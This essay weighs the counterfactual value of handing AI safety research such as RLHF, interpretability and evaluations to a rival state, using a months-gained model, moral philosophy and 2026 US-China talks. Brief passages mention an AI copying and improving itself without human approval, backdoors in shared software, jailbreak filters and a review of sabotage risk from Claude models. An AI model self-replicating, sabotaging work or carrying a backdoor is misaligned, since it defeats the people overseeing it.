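# Counterfactual value of handing AI safety research to a rival state

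## What does it mean to hand safety research to a rival state?

Technical AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend and to find out when they do not. Universities and the companies that build AI produce most of it. States that compete over AI, above all the United States and China, have to decide how much of it to share with each other. One reason to share is that an accident with a rival's AI may do damage far outside the rival's borders. The main worry is that some safety research also makes AI more capable, so sharing it may help the rival build stronger AI.

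The *sender* is the state (or its labs) that hands over the research, and the *recipient* is the rival state (or its labs) that receives it. A *transfer* is any deliberate handover of research, whether a paper, code or an engineer's explanation of how a method works. *Capability spillover* is the gain in the recipient's AI capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety research. How much that gain should count against a transfer depends a good deal on how soon the recipient would have had the technique without help.

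### Safety research and its side effects

Developers train a large language model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but leaves it poor at following instructions. In the second stage, called *post-training*, they shape how it behaves and reasons by training it on example answers, people's judgements and problems with checkable solutions. Much safety work happens at this stage, as does much of the work that makes recent models good at mathematics and programming, and the two use largely the same tools.

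Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a post-training method in which people compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one. Developers train a separate scoring model to predict those choices, then adjust the original model until its answers earn high scores. A company can use RLHF to make a model refuse a request for a bomb recipe, but the same procedure also makes the model better at following instructions and writing answers that customers like. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives RLHF as its example of a safety technique that also improves performance.

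Interpretability research studies how a language model computes its answers using billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. Researchers try to find out which patterns in those numbers correspond to which concepts or steps of reasoning, and they test a finding by altering a pattern and seeing how the output changes. They hope to notice when the reasons a model gives differ from the computation behind its answer. But developers can also use this research to make a model more capable, for example by learning why it fails at arithmetic and fixing the problem.

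To evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities, testers set it tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network or correcting a faulty laboratory protocol, give it the tools and prompts that bring out its best performance, and score how far it gets. Developers can train a model towards any test that measures a skill, and the techniques for bringing out its best performance also work outside the test. Even so, RLHF know-how brings a recipient closer to a stronger product than an evaluation does, because RLHF changes the model itself, while an evaluation only scores it and leaves the recipient with all the training still to do.

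### Forms and channels of transfer

The recipient's gain also depends on what is handed over. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), a paper on whether publishing AI research helps or hinders its misuse, lists things researchers can release, including basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. A recipient who gets only a paper has to rebuild the method it describes, and code removes much of that work. Data can remove more, because in RLHF, for example, the record of which answers people preferred takes money and time to collect.

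Engineers' advice includes details that papers tend to leave out, such as which settings failed or how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. This is *tacit knowledge*, unwritten know-how that passes mainly between people who work together. It matters because a recipient has to make what it receives work in its own systems, a step known as *absorption*. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that groups with little skill find it harder to apply research that comes without code or practical tools, although publication often leads to further work that makes the research easier to apply.

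Scientists have the widest channel for sharing research. Bucknall and colleagues report that US and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the Americans' most frequent foreign partner since 2017, though a large majority of American safety research has no foreign co-author. Scientists also meet unofficially, for example at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants have issued consensus statements calling for cooperation.

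Companies meet through joint ventures, supply chains and research offices abroad. Microsoft opened one such office, Microsoft Research Asia, in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team there under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a way of building neural networks with many more layers than before, and the whole field benefited. Knowledge from the office reached both the United States and China, so it is hard to say which side gave it to the other.

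Governments have done much less. AI first came up at a US-China summit in 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss it, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Each channel has its own checks. An American academic may have to look up a Chinese colleague's institution on sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, the US register of items under export control. Companies must report certain foreign investments to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. Bucknall and colleagues write that the way states manage the risks of their own dealings with a rival is opaque, and that few existing tools account for the specifics of a particular technology. These tools therefore give officials little help in judging what a specific safety technique would do for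 a rival.

### Why help a rival, and what could go wrong

Some harms cross borders. If an AI system in one country began to copy and improve itself without human approval, the other country would be exposed too. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a state could share techniques that reliably lower this risk, provided that the techniques reduce risk for the world as a whole and sharing them gives away no commercial or military secrets. As a precedent, they cite the United States sharing with the Soviet Union, during the Cold War, basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Rivals also cooperate to make each other's conduct more predictable, which helps prevent escalation over a misunderstanding, and to split costs that neither could bear alone, as with the International Space Station.

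Talks on AI safety can also serve less generous motives. Former US officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that such talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. It isn't obvious that this justifies handing over research as well as talking.

Against these benefits Bucknall and colleagues set four risks of cooperating with a rival on safety research:

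1. It could advance the global frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. Safety and capability may rise together, or a safety advance may make a system fit for uses that were out of reach before.
2. It could differentially advance the rival's capabilities. A state in the lead may help its rival to catch up, either through the results of the research or through the knowledge and resources that the rival gets access to along the way.
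3. It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technologies. A test of whether a model can help to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon may itself contain knowledge about such weapons.
4. It could give someone an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides develop together.

The argument about counterfactual value concerns the risk that a transfer differentially advances the rival's capabilities, helping it catch up. This risk depends on where the rival stands now and where it would have stood in six months without the transfer. The risk of advancing the global frontier might be a reason not to do the research at all, even alone and in secret. Leaked weapons knowledge and hidden backdoors call for security measures, and the size of these two risks has little to do with how good the rival's engineers are. The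 four risks also vary across kinds of safety research, and Bucknall and colleagues consider methods for verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols, the areas best suited to cooperation.

### Counterfactual value and counterfactual possession

The *counterfactual value* of an action is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a driver gives a neighbour a lift to the station. If a bus would have come ten minutes later, the lift saves the neighbour ten minutes. If no bus runs that day, the neighbour would have stayed at home without the lift. The same drive therefore has a different counterfactual value in each case. This also applies to harm. If the neighbour is on the way to start a quarrel, the driver brings the quarrel forward by ten minutes when there is a bus and makes it possible when there isn't.

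Shevlane and Dafoe apply this way of counting to the publication of research. They use the term *counterfactual possession* for cases where a would-be attacker "acquires the relevant knowledge even without publication", and they argue that publication has less effect when this is likely. They name three ways it can happen.

One route is independent discovery, where the actor works out the research itself. How likely this is depends on where expertise and resources lie. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a spectrum from potential attackers with none of the relevant skill to those with world-leading skill. A rival state with its own large AI labs sits towards the skilled end.

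Another route is sharing among the actors concerned. If knowledge passes readily between them, a discovery by any one soon reaches the rest, so sharing multiplies the effect of independent discovery. For a rival state, the equivalent would be a technique that spreads from one of its labs to the others, or reaches it from a friendly country.

The remaining way for the rival state to get the result is from someone else's published work. Another group may be about to release it, or the existing literature may already contain most of it.

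A case from 2019 shows how these routes can work. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but at first withheld the larger versions because it worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, partly to show that a malicious actor could do so without much trouble. After that, anyone could get such a model without OpenAI's help or the skill to build one.

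Shevlane and Dafoe do not weigh the three routes equally. They hold that researchers should leave expected publication by others out of the decision and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every group justifies publishing by expecting the others to publish, the expectation becomes self-fulfilling. It is harder to say whether a government should accept the same restriction when it deals with a rival, since it usually has no say over what foreign universities and companies release.

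Shevlane and Dafoe's framework needs some adapting because it covers deliberate misuse and sets aside structural effects of spreading technology such as military instability, which is a large part of what a state fears when a rival's AI improves. The idea of counterfactual possession still applies because it concerns who would know what, and when, whatever they then do with the knowledge. It applies to benefits as well as harms. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders would have reached a protective insight by themselves, and by the same logic a safety technique that the recipient was about to discover brings little extra safety. But an actor who could never have found a technique may also be unable to use it, so those who gain most are able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

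### Contact between the United States and China in 2026

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Officials first discussed AI safety in September, during trade talks on the eve of Xi's state visit to Washington, according to *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (杨, 2026), a report from Chinese state radio. During the visit, the two sides agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Both governments issued statements confirming this, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it remained unclear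 which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the most technical item on the reported agenda. If the two governments shared these practices in any detail, they would be transferring evaluation research to each other. Bessent did not mention sharing training methods or interpretability work.

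It is unconfirmed whether the November round took place. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the talks were still to come on 17 November, and neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said afterwards that one of the main results was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report on his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention a session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing methods.

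Trump and Xi openly disagreed about global AI rules. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control, Euronews reported in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). China's foreign ministry had said in September that it wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to continue its dialogue with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

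Bessent also said after Shenzhen that American labs needed to keep their technological lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using against computer systems. That same week, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. A government that sees its lead as its defence will judge a proposed transfer largely by how much it would shrink that lead, which it cannot work out without estimating how long the recipient would have needed to produce the research itself.

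## When does spillover count against sharing?

Spillover could count against sharing safety research even if the rival would eventually have made the same discoveries, according to *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND. Besides the familiar cases of RLHF and evaluations, RAND cites interpretability, where discoveries have in a few cases inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems. The new designs were no safer but more efficient, which helps developers who are short of computing power, as Chinese developers are under US export controls. People who favour sharing often argue that the rival would have got the technique anyway. On this view, China's researchers are good enough to discover most of the same things eventually, so secrecy may only delay them. RAND accepts that there is some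 truth in this, but replies that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading labs becomes much faster.

Both sides could be right, since a delay could last two weeks or two years. They need to settle how long the delay would be and how much each month of it matters.

### From "anyway" to "when"

Step by step, the argument for discounting spillover runs like this:

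1. A harm counts against a transfer only so far as the transfer brings it about, brings it forward or makes it worse.
2. Spillover does harm only while the recipient has a working version of the technique.
3. Without the transfer, the recipient may still get a working version at some later date, from its own labs or from published work.
4. From that later date on, the recipient is no more capable than it would have been without the transfer.
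5. Therefore spillover counts against the transfer only for the months by which the transfer brings the working version forward.
6. If the transfer doesn't bring it forward at all, spillover is no reason to withhold the research.

The conclusion depends on a moral claim about which harms count, which philosophers have disputed since the 1970s, and a factual claim that the recipient ends up no more capable. The factual claim is only roughly true. If a lab receives a technique in March that it would otherwise have found in November, it can spend the months in between building on it, and the researchers who were looking for it can work on something else. In December the lab may still be ahead of where it would have been. Where such a head start lasts, the sender should count each month gained more heavily against sharing.

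Saying that something would have happened anyway leaves out when it would have happened. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which one person does something that will kill a man within minutes, and a second person shoots him dead before it takes effect. Petersson applies a test from another philosopher, David Lewis, under which one event causes another if, without it, the other would not have happened, or would have happened in a different way or at a different time. By this test the shot caused the man's death, even though it shortened his life by only a few minutes and he would have died that evening whatever the second person did.

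By the same test, a transfer that gives the recipient a technique in March instead of November is a cause of what the recipient does with it over the summer. The sender bears some responsibility for that use, even though the recipient would have had the technique in November anyway, but not for everything the recipient ever does with it. The natural unit for the harm is *months gained*, meaning how much earlier the recipient has a working version because of the transfer.

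### Counting the months

A simple model turns the argument into a number. It is only an illustration, with invented figures. Four quantities describe the recipient's position:

- r is the rate at which the recipient finds the technique by itself, per month. If r is 0.04, it has roughly a 4% chance each month.
- a is the number of months it needs for absorption once someone has explained or published the technique.
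- p is the number of months until someone else publishes it.
- H is the number of months until the technique is of no further use, for instance because something better has replaced it.

The transfer makes a difference in month t only if the recipient has had time to absorb what it received, which takes a months, so t must be greater than a. The recipient must also not have found the technique by itself. If it would find the technique at a steady rate r, the probability that it has not done so by month t is e^(−rt). If someone publishes the technique after p months, the recipient needs another a months to absorb the publication, so t must be less than a + p. The technique must also still be useful, so t must be less than H.

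To get the expected months gained, G, add up the probability e^(−rt) over the whole stretch from a to either a + p or H, whichever comes sooner. The result is:

G = (e^(−ra) − e^(−r × min(a+p, H))) / r, if a is below H

If a is H or more, the technique is obsolete before the recipient can get it working, and G is zero.

Suppose r is 0.04, a is 4 and H is 24. On its own and with no deadline, this recipient would take 25 months on average to find the technique. If nobody ever publishes it, the stretch runs from month 4 to month 24. A recipient with no chance of finding the technique would gain all 20 months, but this one might find it at any point, so its expected gain is about 11.7 months. If someone will publish in six months, the stretch ends at month 10 and the expected gain falls to about 4.5 months. If the technique is already public, the gain is zero, because the recipient could start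 absorbing it today without help.

Outcomes vary widely around these averages. If nobody publishes, there is a 15% chance that the recipient finds the technique on its own before it has absorbed the transfer, in which case it gains nothing. There is a 38% chance that it would not have found the technique within the 24 months, in which case it gains the full 20 months. A government that fears the worst outcome more than the average one has reason to consider the 38% chance of a 20-month gain as well as the 11.7-month average.

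Doubt about the publication date can also change the estimated gain substantially. Suppose officials are 90% sure that a foreign university will publish the technique next month, and think that otherwise nobody will. If they plan on publication next month, they estimate a gain of 0.8 months. If they weigh both possibilities, they estimate 1.9 months, most of which comes from the 10% chance that the paper never appears.

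An example in Parfit's rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) explains why officials should weigh both. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts as water rises, and nobody knows which. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and a second gate does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. The rescuers should close the third gate because its expected result is better than gambling on either shaft, even though one of the other gates would certainly save all ten.

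The model treats r as constant, but in real research it seldom is. A lab's chance of finding something usually rises as related results come out, and it may jump when a competitor announces that a technique works, even if the competitor doesn't explain how. A sender that publicizes a method but refuses to share it has therefore already given the rival some useful information.

### Safety months and capability months

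A transfer also does good, or there would be no point in it. Let s be the worth to the sender of one month in which the recipient's AI is safer because of the technique, and let c be the cost to the sender of one month in which it is more capable. Then:

net value = s × G(safety use) − c × G(capability use)

The benefit and the harm of sharing both depend on how many months sooner the recipient gets the technique. If the recipient would have found it by November anyway, it would have had both the safety and the capability from then on. Advocates of sharing sometimes overlook this. They can't argue that giving RLHF to a rival did little harm because the rival would have worked it out within the year, and also credit sharing with many years of better-behaved models.

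If the recipient would start both uses on the same dates, the two Gs are equal and the formula simplifies to (s − c) × G, so whether the transfer is worthwhile depends only on whether s is larger than c. The prospect of publication reduces the harm of a bad transfer but never makes the transfer beneficial. For example, if a month of safety does 3 arbitrary units of good and a month of capability does 5 units of harm, a transfer to the recipient from the worked case has a net value of −23.5 if nobody ever publishes the technique, −9.1 if someone publishes it in six months, and 0 if it is already public.

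The discount also reduces the benefit of good transfers. If s is larger than c, the sender does the most good by sharing research the recipient would not soon have had otherwise, and hardly any by sending research that is about to appear in a journal. A government that hands over only public material can be confident of doing little harm, but it should expect about as little benefit.

The exception is help that changes only the date of the safety use. Suppose the sender's engineers show the recipient how to fit a published evaluation into its pre-release checks, so that the evaluation is in use after one month instead of four. This brings the safety date forward by up to three months, but it may do nothing for the recipient's capabilities, which the recipient could already have improved by training on the same published test. For this case, the count in the formula's safety term begins at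 month 1, and the rest of the formula stays the same. The table gives the results for the same recipient.

| When the research becomes public | Safety months gained, with help | Capability months gained | Break-even c/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.4 | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| In 12 months | 10.8 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| In 6 months | 7.3 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| In 3 months | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Already public | 2.7 | 0 | No limit |

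The last column is the safety months divided by the capability months. Sharing is worthwhile if c/s, the harm of a month of capability relative to the benefit of a month of safety, is below this ratio. In the example, c/s is 5/3, or about 1.7, which is slightly above the ratio if the research will be public in six months and well below it if the research will be public in three. So it does matter that the rival would soon have had the technique anyway, provided that the sender adds something to safety that the rival would not have had.

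Help of this kind is easier to imagine for evaluations than for RLHF. An engineer who explains how to keep an RLHF run stable improves the recipient's training for any purpose, so both dates move together. The table is also based on the assumption that the recipient will use the technique for safety at all, which isn't certain.

The dates can also differ for other reasons. A company has a commercial motive to look for anything that improves its models, and may put less effort into the safety use of the same idea. The recipient's r is then higher for capability than for safety. If r for the safety use were 0.02 instead of 0.04, with no help from engineers and no publication, the transfer would gain 15.2 months of safety and 11.7 months of capability. But r can also be higher for safety. Where people misuse AI on platforms such as Facebook, Shevlane and Dafoe expect the defenders, large technology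 companies with many AI researchers, to be the most likely to discover the relevant insight without help. Disclosure then helps the defenders less than it helps the attackers. A rival's labs may likewise quickly find safety methods that their own customers demand.

RAND raises a further harm. A state with more trustworthy AI is more likely to use it in weapons and other critical systems, just as a driver with good seatbelts and brakes may go faster, and the AI might still be unreliable enough to start a crisis. A similar fear about Pakistan was one reason American officials did not share devices that guard nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. This harm comes from the safety use and begins on the same date, so it belongs on the safety side of the sum and lowers s. If it is large enough to make s negative, help with adoption makes matters worse.

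Faster progress, which RAND mentions, would change both how many months the recipient gains and how much each month matters. If all AI research ran twice as fast, the recipient in the worked example would find the technique twice as quickly, absorb it in two months and have no use for it after twelve. Without publication, its gain would fall from 11.7 months to 5.9. Each month would contain twice as much progress, so if c, the harm per month, also doubled, the total harm would stay the same. But the harm would grow if something else didn't speed up. If publication still took six months, for example because journals were slow, the gain would fall only from 4.5 months to 4.1, and the total harm would almost double. In a faster field, officials can therefore rely less on a rival soon reading about a technique.

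### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The premise that a sender is responsible only for the difference it makes has a bad reputation because people use it to excuse terrible things. The standard examination of this excuse is the philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it otherwise. Defenders of British arms sales to South Africa made the same argument. Glover points out that it would excuse almost any wrong, even contract killing, because someone else is always willing to do it.

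Politicians still use the excuse. After police in Hong Kong fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said, "They could buy CS gas from the US." Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. It is most awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* that they can condemn an act only when it makes a difference. They therefore seem unable to condemn one of many similar acts that do harm only in large numbers, even though that harm is what seems wrong with the act.

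The argument is stronger for a safety transfer than for an arms sale. Christensen assumes for the sake of discussion that arms sales do no good that could outweigh the harm, whereas a safety transfer is supposed to make the recipient's AI less dangerous to everyone. A government also doesn't have to be consequentialist to care about months gained. MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration. Still, several replies to the excuse apply to safety research, and some of them change the calculation.

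One of Glover's replies concerns harms that are too small to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral qualms, so each instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, and calls this the principle of divisibility. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, applies the same reasoning to pollution, where each contribution is usually too small to measure.

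Small disclosures can also add up when states share research. If each of twenty documents brings a rival's technique forward by two weeks, an official who clears them one at a time may find each one harmless, though together they move the rival ahead by 40 weeks. For this sort of reason, Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers assess a whole strand of work rather than a single paper. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, some people objected that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. Later models, including Grover from the University of Washington, partly removed that obstacle by taking instructions such as an article's title.

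Glover thinks the most promising reply to the weapons scientist is to look at side effects. The scientist could do something useful instead, and a refusal on principle may influence colleagues. Repeated influence of this kind can become what Glover calls a spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. If one lab gives a technique to a rival because it expects other labs to do so soon, its example makes them more likely to do so. The date p in the formula then depends partly on what the sender does, and a sender that treats p as fixed will underestimate its own effect.

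Other side effects reach beyond the recipient. Shevlane and Dafoe argue for considering all the likely wrongdoers, not only the most capable, in response to the claim in the GPT-2 debate that hostile states could do the research themselves. A rival state's best lab may gain only a month from a transfer, but a weaker lab or an allied government that would never have found the technique gains much more if it is passed on. The sender has to work out G for each of them.

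Christensen notes that an additional arms seller may drive down prices, so that an oppressive regime can buy more weapons than it otherwise could. In research, the equivalent effect is on quality. A rival that would have had some version of a technique by the summer might have had a slower or less reliable one, so the right comparison is with the date on which it would have had a version as good as the sender's. Christensen's main reply is that arms sales also do harm through what they express. Each seller adds to this harm, so the presence of another willing seller doesn't cancel it. There seems to be little equivalent when one state gives another a method for testing AI.

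Some people would refuse to take part in a wrong whatever the results. Glover names this attitude after the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that an ordinary brave person should take no part in lies, even if lies come to rule the world. Glover admires such people but rejects the principle, because others may suffer as a result of their refusal. A state that refuses on principle to contribute safety research to a rival's AI leaves the risk of accidents higher than if it had shared. Many of the people an accident might harm live outside both states and had no say in the refusal.

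### A rule for the whole field

Shevlane and Dafoe's field-wide rule ignores expected publication by others. In the model, this means setting p so high that it drops out, while r still counts. For a technique that someone else will publish in six months, the rule raises the months gained from 4.5 to 11.7. The rule also disregards the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. The bandits example shows why someone might want such a rule, since many small additions can add up to a large one. The rule seems too strict for a technique that is already fully public, because labs can't withdraw the technique by adopting a rule now.

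The rule is one of a family of moral tests based on the question "what if everyone did that?", and Glover doubts that these tests can help. He relies on an objection by the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But if every scientist took such a job only when an equally qualified person would otherwise have taken it, the amount of weapons research would stay the same. When the act is described in full, the test gives the same verdict as judging the act by its consequences.

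One can block this move by leaving other people's behaviour out of the description, as Shevlane and Dafoe in effect do. Glover objects that other people's behaviour affects the outcome. A state that relies on nuclear deterrence and ignores how other states will respond might conclude that it ought to disarm, and might be destroyed if it disarmed alone.

When the safety and capability dates move together, the sign of the net value doesn't depend on p, so the sender reaches the same decision with or without the field-wide rule. The rule matters when the sender offers help with adoption. In the example with s at 3 and c at 5, such a transfer is worth about +3 on net if the research will be public in three months. Under the field-wide rule, which doesn't count that publication, the value is about −15. A state that followed the rule would therefore refuse to help its rival with a safety method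 that everyone could read about three months later. Refusing would make sense if it led other labs to hold back too, but if they published on schedule, the state would have lost more in safety than it saved in capability.

### Harms that several senders do together

Parfit once thought that the excuse rested on a mistake about responsibility. In a case from 1984, two people shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither made a difference to whether or when he died. The mistake, as Petersson quotes Parfit, is to suppose that if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act are relevant. On this view, the two killers acted wrongly because together they harmed the man. By the same reasoning, if two labs gave a rival the same technique on the same day, neither could excuse itself by saying that the other would have done it.

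Four years later, in the 1988 draft, Parfit withdrew this, saying that the mistake was his own and that one never needs to appeal to what people do together. He argues that killing is wrong only if it shortens the victim's life, and neither shot did. But this doesn't excuse the killers, because what people ought to do depends on what they have reason to believe at the time. If neither knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was cutting a life short. If they had agreed to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, a later paper in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, also defends the view that harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. It adds that giving up the idea of group harm has less radical consequences for wrongness and responsibility than people may think.

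Applied to sharing, Parfit's revised view implies that when several people could improve the outcome together but nobody could alone, each should still aim for the better outcome if trying can do no harm and there is the slightest chance that enough others will try.

Suppose two labs could each give a rival the same technique on the same day, and c is larger than s, so the rival having it would do more harm than good. If one lab shares the technique, the other changes nothing by holding back, because the rival gets the same safety and capability that day anyway. If both hold back, the rival goes without, which is better. Holding back is therefore never worse than sharing and may be better. If a lab expects the other to share, it may expect no added harm from sharing too, but that doesn't give it a reason to share.

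The case changes if a lab's engineers would have helped the rival adopt the safety method, because staying out then gives up months of safety progress. The lab now has to predict what the other lab will do, as in what Parfit calls coordination problems. Holding back makes things worse if only one lab does it, but may make them better if both do. Parfit advises doing whatever has the best expected result given the evidence about other people, and accepting that this will sometimes lead everyone to a worse outcome than they could have reached together.

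### Evidence, and who can set the rule

It is easy to claim that a rival state would have made the same gains without the shared research, but hard to check. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, used to make a similar argument, telling readers that if they turned a job down, someone else would take it, so their true impact was smaller than it looked. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) partly retreats from that position. In it, 80,000 Hours wrote that anyone who wants to be confident of a low impact on these grounds needs a much more detailed analysis, of the kind it had done for doctors. It suggested asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire the applicant. A rival state is unlikely to answer such a question truthfully, but its papers, products and recruitment are some evidence of how close it is to making the same gains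 itself.

Christensen explains why a sender needs the evidence beforehand. In one of his examples, a seller believes on good evidence that nobody else is offering a regime the same weapons in the same quantity or at the same price. After the sale, it turns out that other suppliers were offering them, so the sale made no difference, but the seller had strong reasons at the time not to make it. In another example, an official approves a sale without looking at the evidence, which would have shown that the sale made no difference. Christensen thinks this official also acts wrongly in a sense. An official who clears a transfer because "they probably have it already", without checking, is in a similar position.

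Christensen also says the excuse holds only if government B would have supplied the weapons had government A not done so, and A could not have changed that. A single AI lab usually meets this condition because it can't stop other labs from publishing. A government can sometimes set the rule for all its labs, for example by restricting what they may export, and then it can't treat their publications as inevitable. In Parfit's general version of this distinction, a person deciding what to do treats other people's acts as part of the circumstances, but a group deciding what to do is choosing its members' acts.

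This suggests that a sender should count only the expected publications that it can't or won't prevent. Suppose an American lab plans to publish a technique in six months, a European university will publish it in twelve, and the recipient is China, as in the worked example. Another American lab considering sharing the technique now should count 4.5 months gained. If the US government would otherwise stop the American publication, it should count 8.1 months, because it can't stop the European one. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, which covers the whole field, would give 11.7 months.

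The government may use the figure of 8.1 only if it would actually stop the American publication. Doing so would have drawbacks, since published safety research also reaches American labs and friendly countries, and outsiders need some openness to see what the labs are doing. If officials don't intend to stop publication, the technique will be public in six months whatever they decide about the transfer, and 4.5 is the right figure for them too.

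## What would the rival learn from public sources anyway?

Much AI safety research is already public. Researchers described RLHF in open papers from 2017 onwards, and in 2022 OpenAI published an account of how it had used the method to make GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, follow instructions. A state that explained the basic method to a rival today would not help the rival learn it any sooner. But a leading lab's current version of RLHF includes data and years of adjustments that no paper contains. Whether a technique is public therefore depends on which version the sender means to hand over.

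### What the labs publish and what they hold back

Computer scientists have long posted papers online before peer review, partly to prove that they were first. Welch and Schneider (2023), in *AI's Regulatory Future*, asked Matt Sheehan and Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, what this meant for relations with China. Sheehan argued that ending joint research would not keep American results from Chinese researchers, since anyone with basic coding skills, data and computing power could reproduce a result once the paper was online. But Pouget said companies were becoming less open. They had accepted openness because papers built their reputation and attracted talent, and because few results made money before ChatGPT.

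AI labs have released some safety work in full and some only in part. In May 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released open-source tools for circuit tracing, an interpretability method that maps the steps by which a model reaches an answer. Anyone can use them on an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters are free to download. Earlier that year Anthropic had described its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop people from tricking a model into helping with weapons. The paper explained how to train such filters on examples written by a language model, but Anthropic did not release the filters it uses on its own products. A Chinese lab could start on either method without American help, though the filters would take more work.

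Companies also withhold evidence about their own systems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, access to internal data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this material might speed up its competitors' work. A rival can still learn from the public version that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research, but it can't learn how Anthropic achieved this.

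In a case like this, no one else is expected to publish the findings soon, so p, the number of months until someone else does, is large. The main reason to discount the spillover is then the chance that the recipient would discover the findings independently. The redactions are weak evidence of how many months a rival state would gain, because a company has commercial reasons to keep secrets from its domestic competitors.

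METR's earlier work lost less to redaction. Its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 omitted some details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, who answered readers' questions for METR, said these omissions did not affect the conclusions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and the public version of that report lacked five passages that METR had seen. The comparison is poor evidence that labs now publish less about safety methods in general, because these documents had different subjects and a study of what speeds up AI research is bound to contain more that competitors want.

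Withholding also makes it harder for a rival to judge whether the sender's own systems are safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because METR had read a private version of the report and other internal data, officials in Beijing would have to take part of its judgement on trust.

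### What a paper leaves out

Papers tend to omit settings and dead ends, which other labs then have to work out for themselves. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities of how models similar to GPT-3 spread, gives some idea of what this costs. It estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on computing for GPT-3's final training run, and $49 million including trial and error and preliminary experiments. When Meta set out to copy GPT-3, it had OpenAI's paper, better chips and more public software. Its computing bill was much smaller, about $6 million, but only $1.7 million of this went on the final run, and the other 70% or so went on experiments and false starts.

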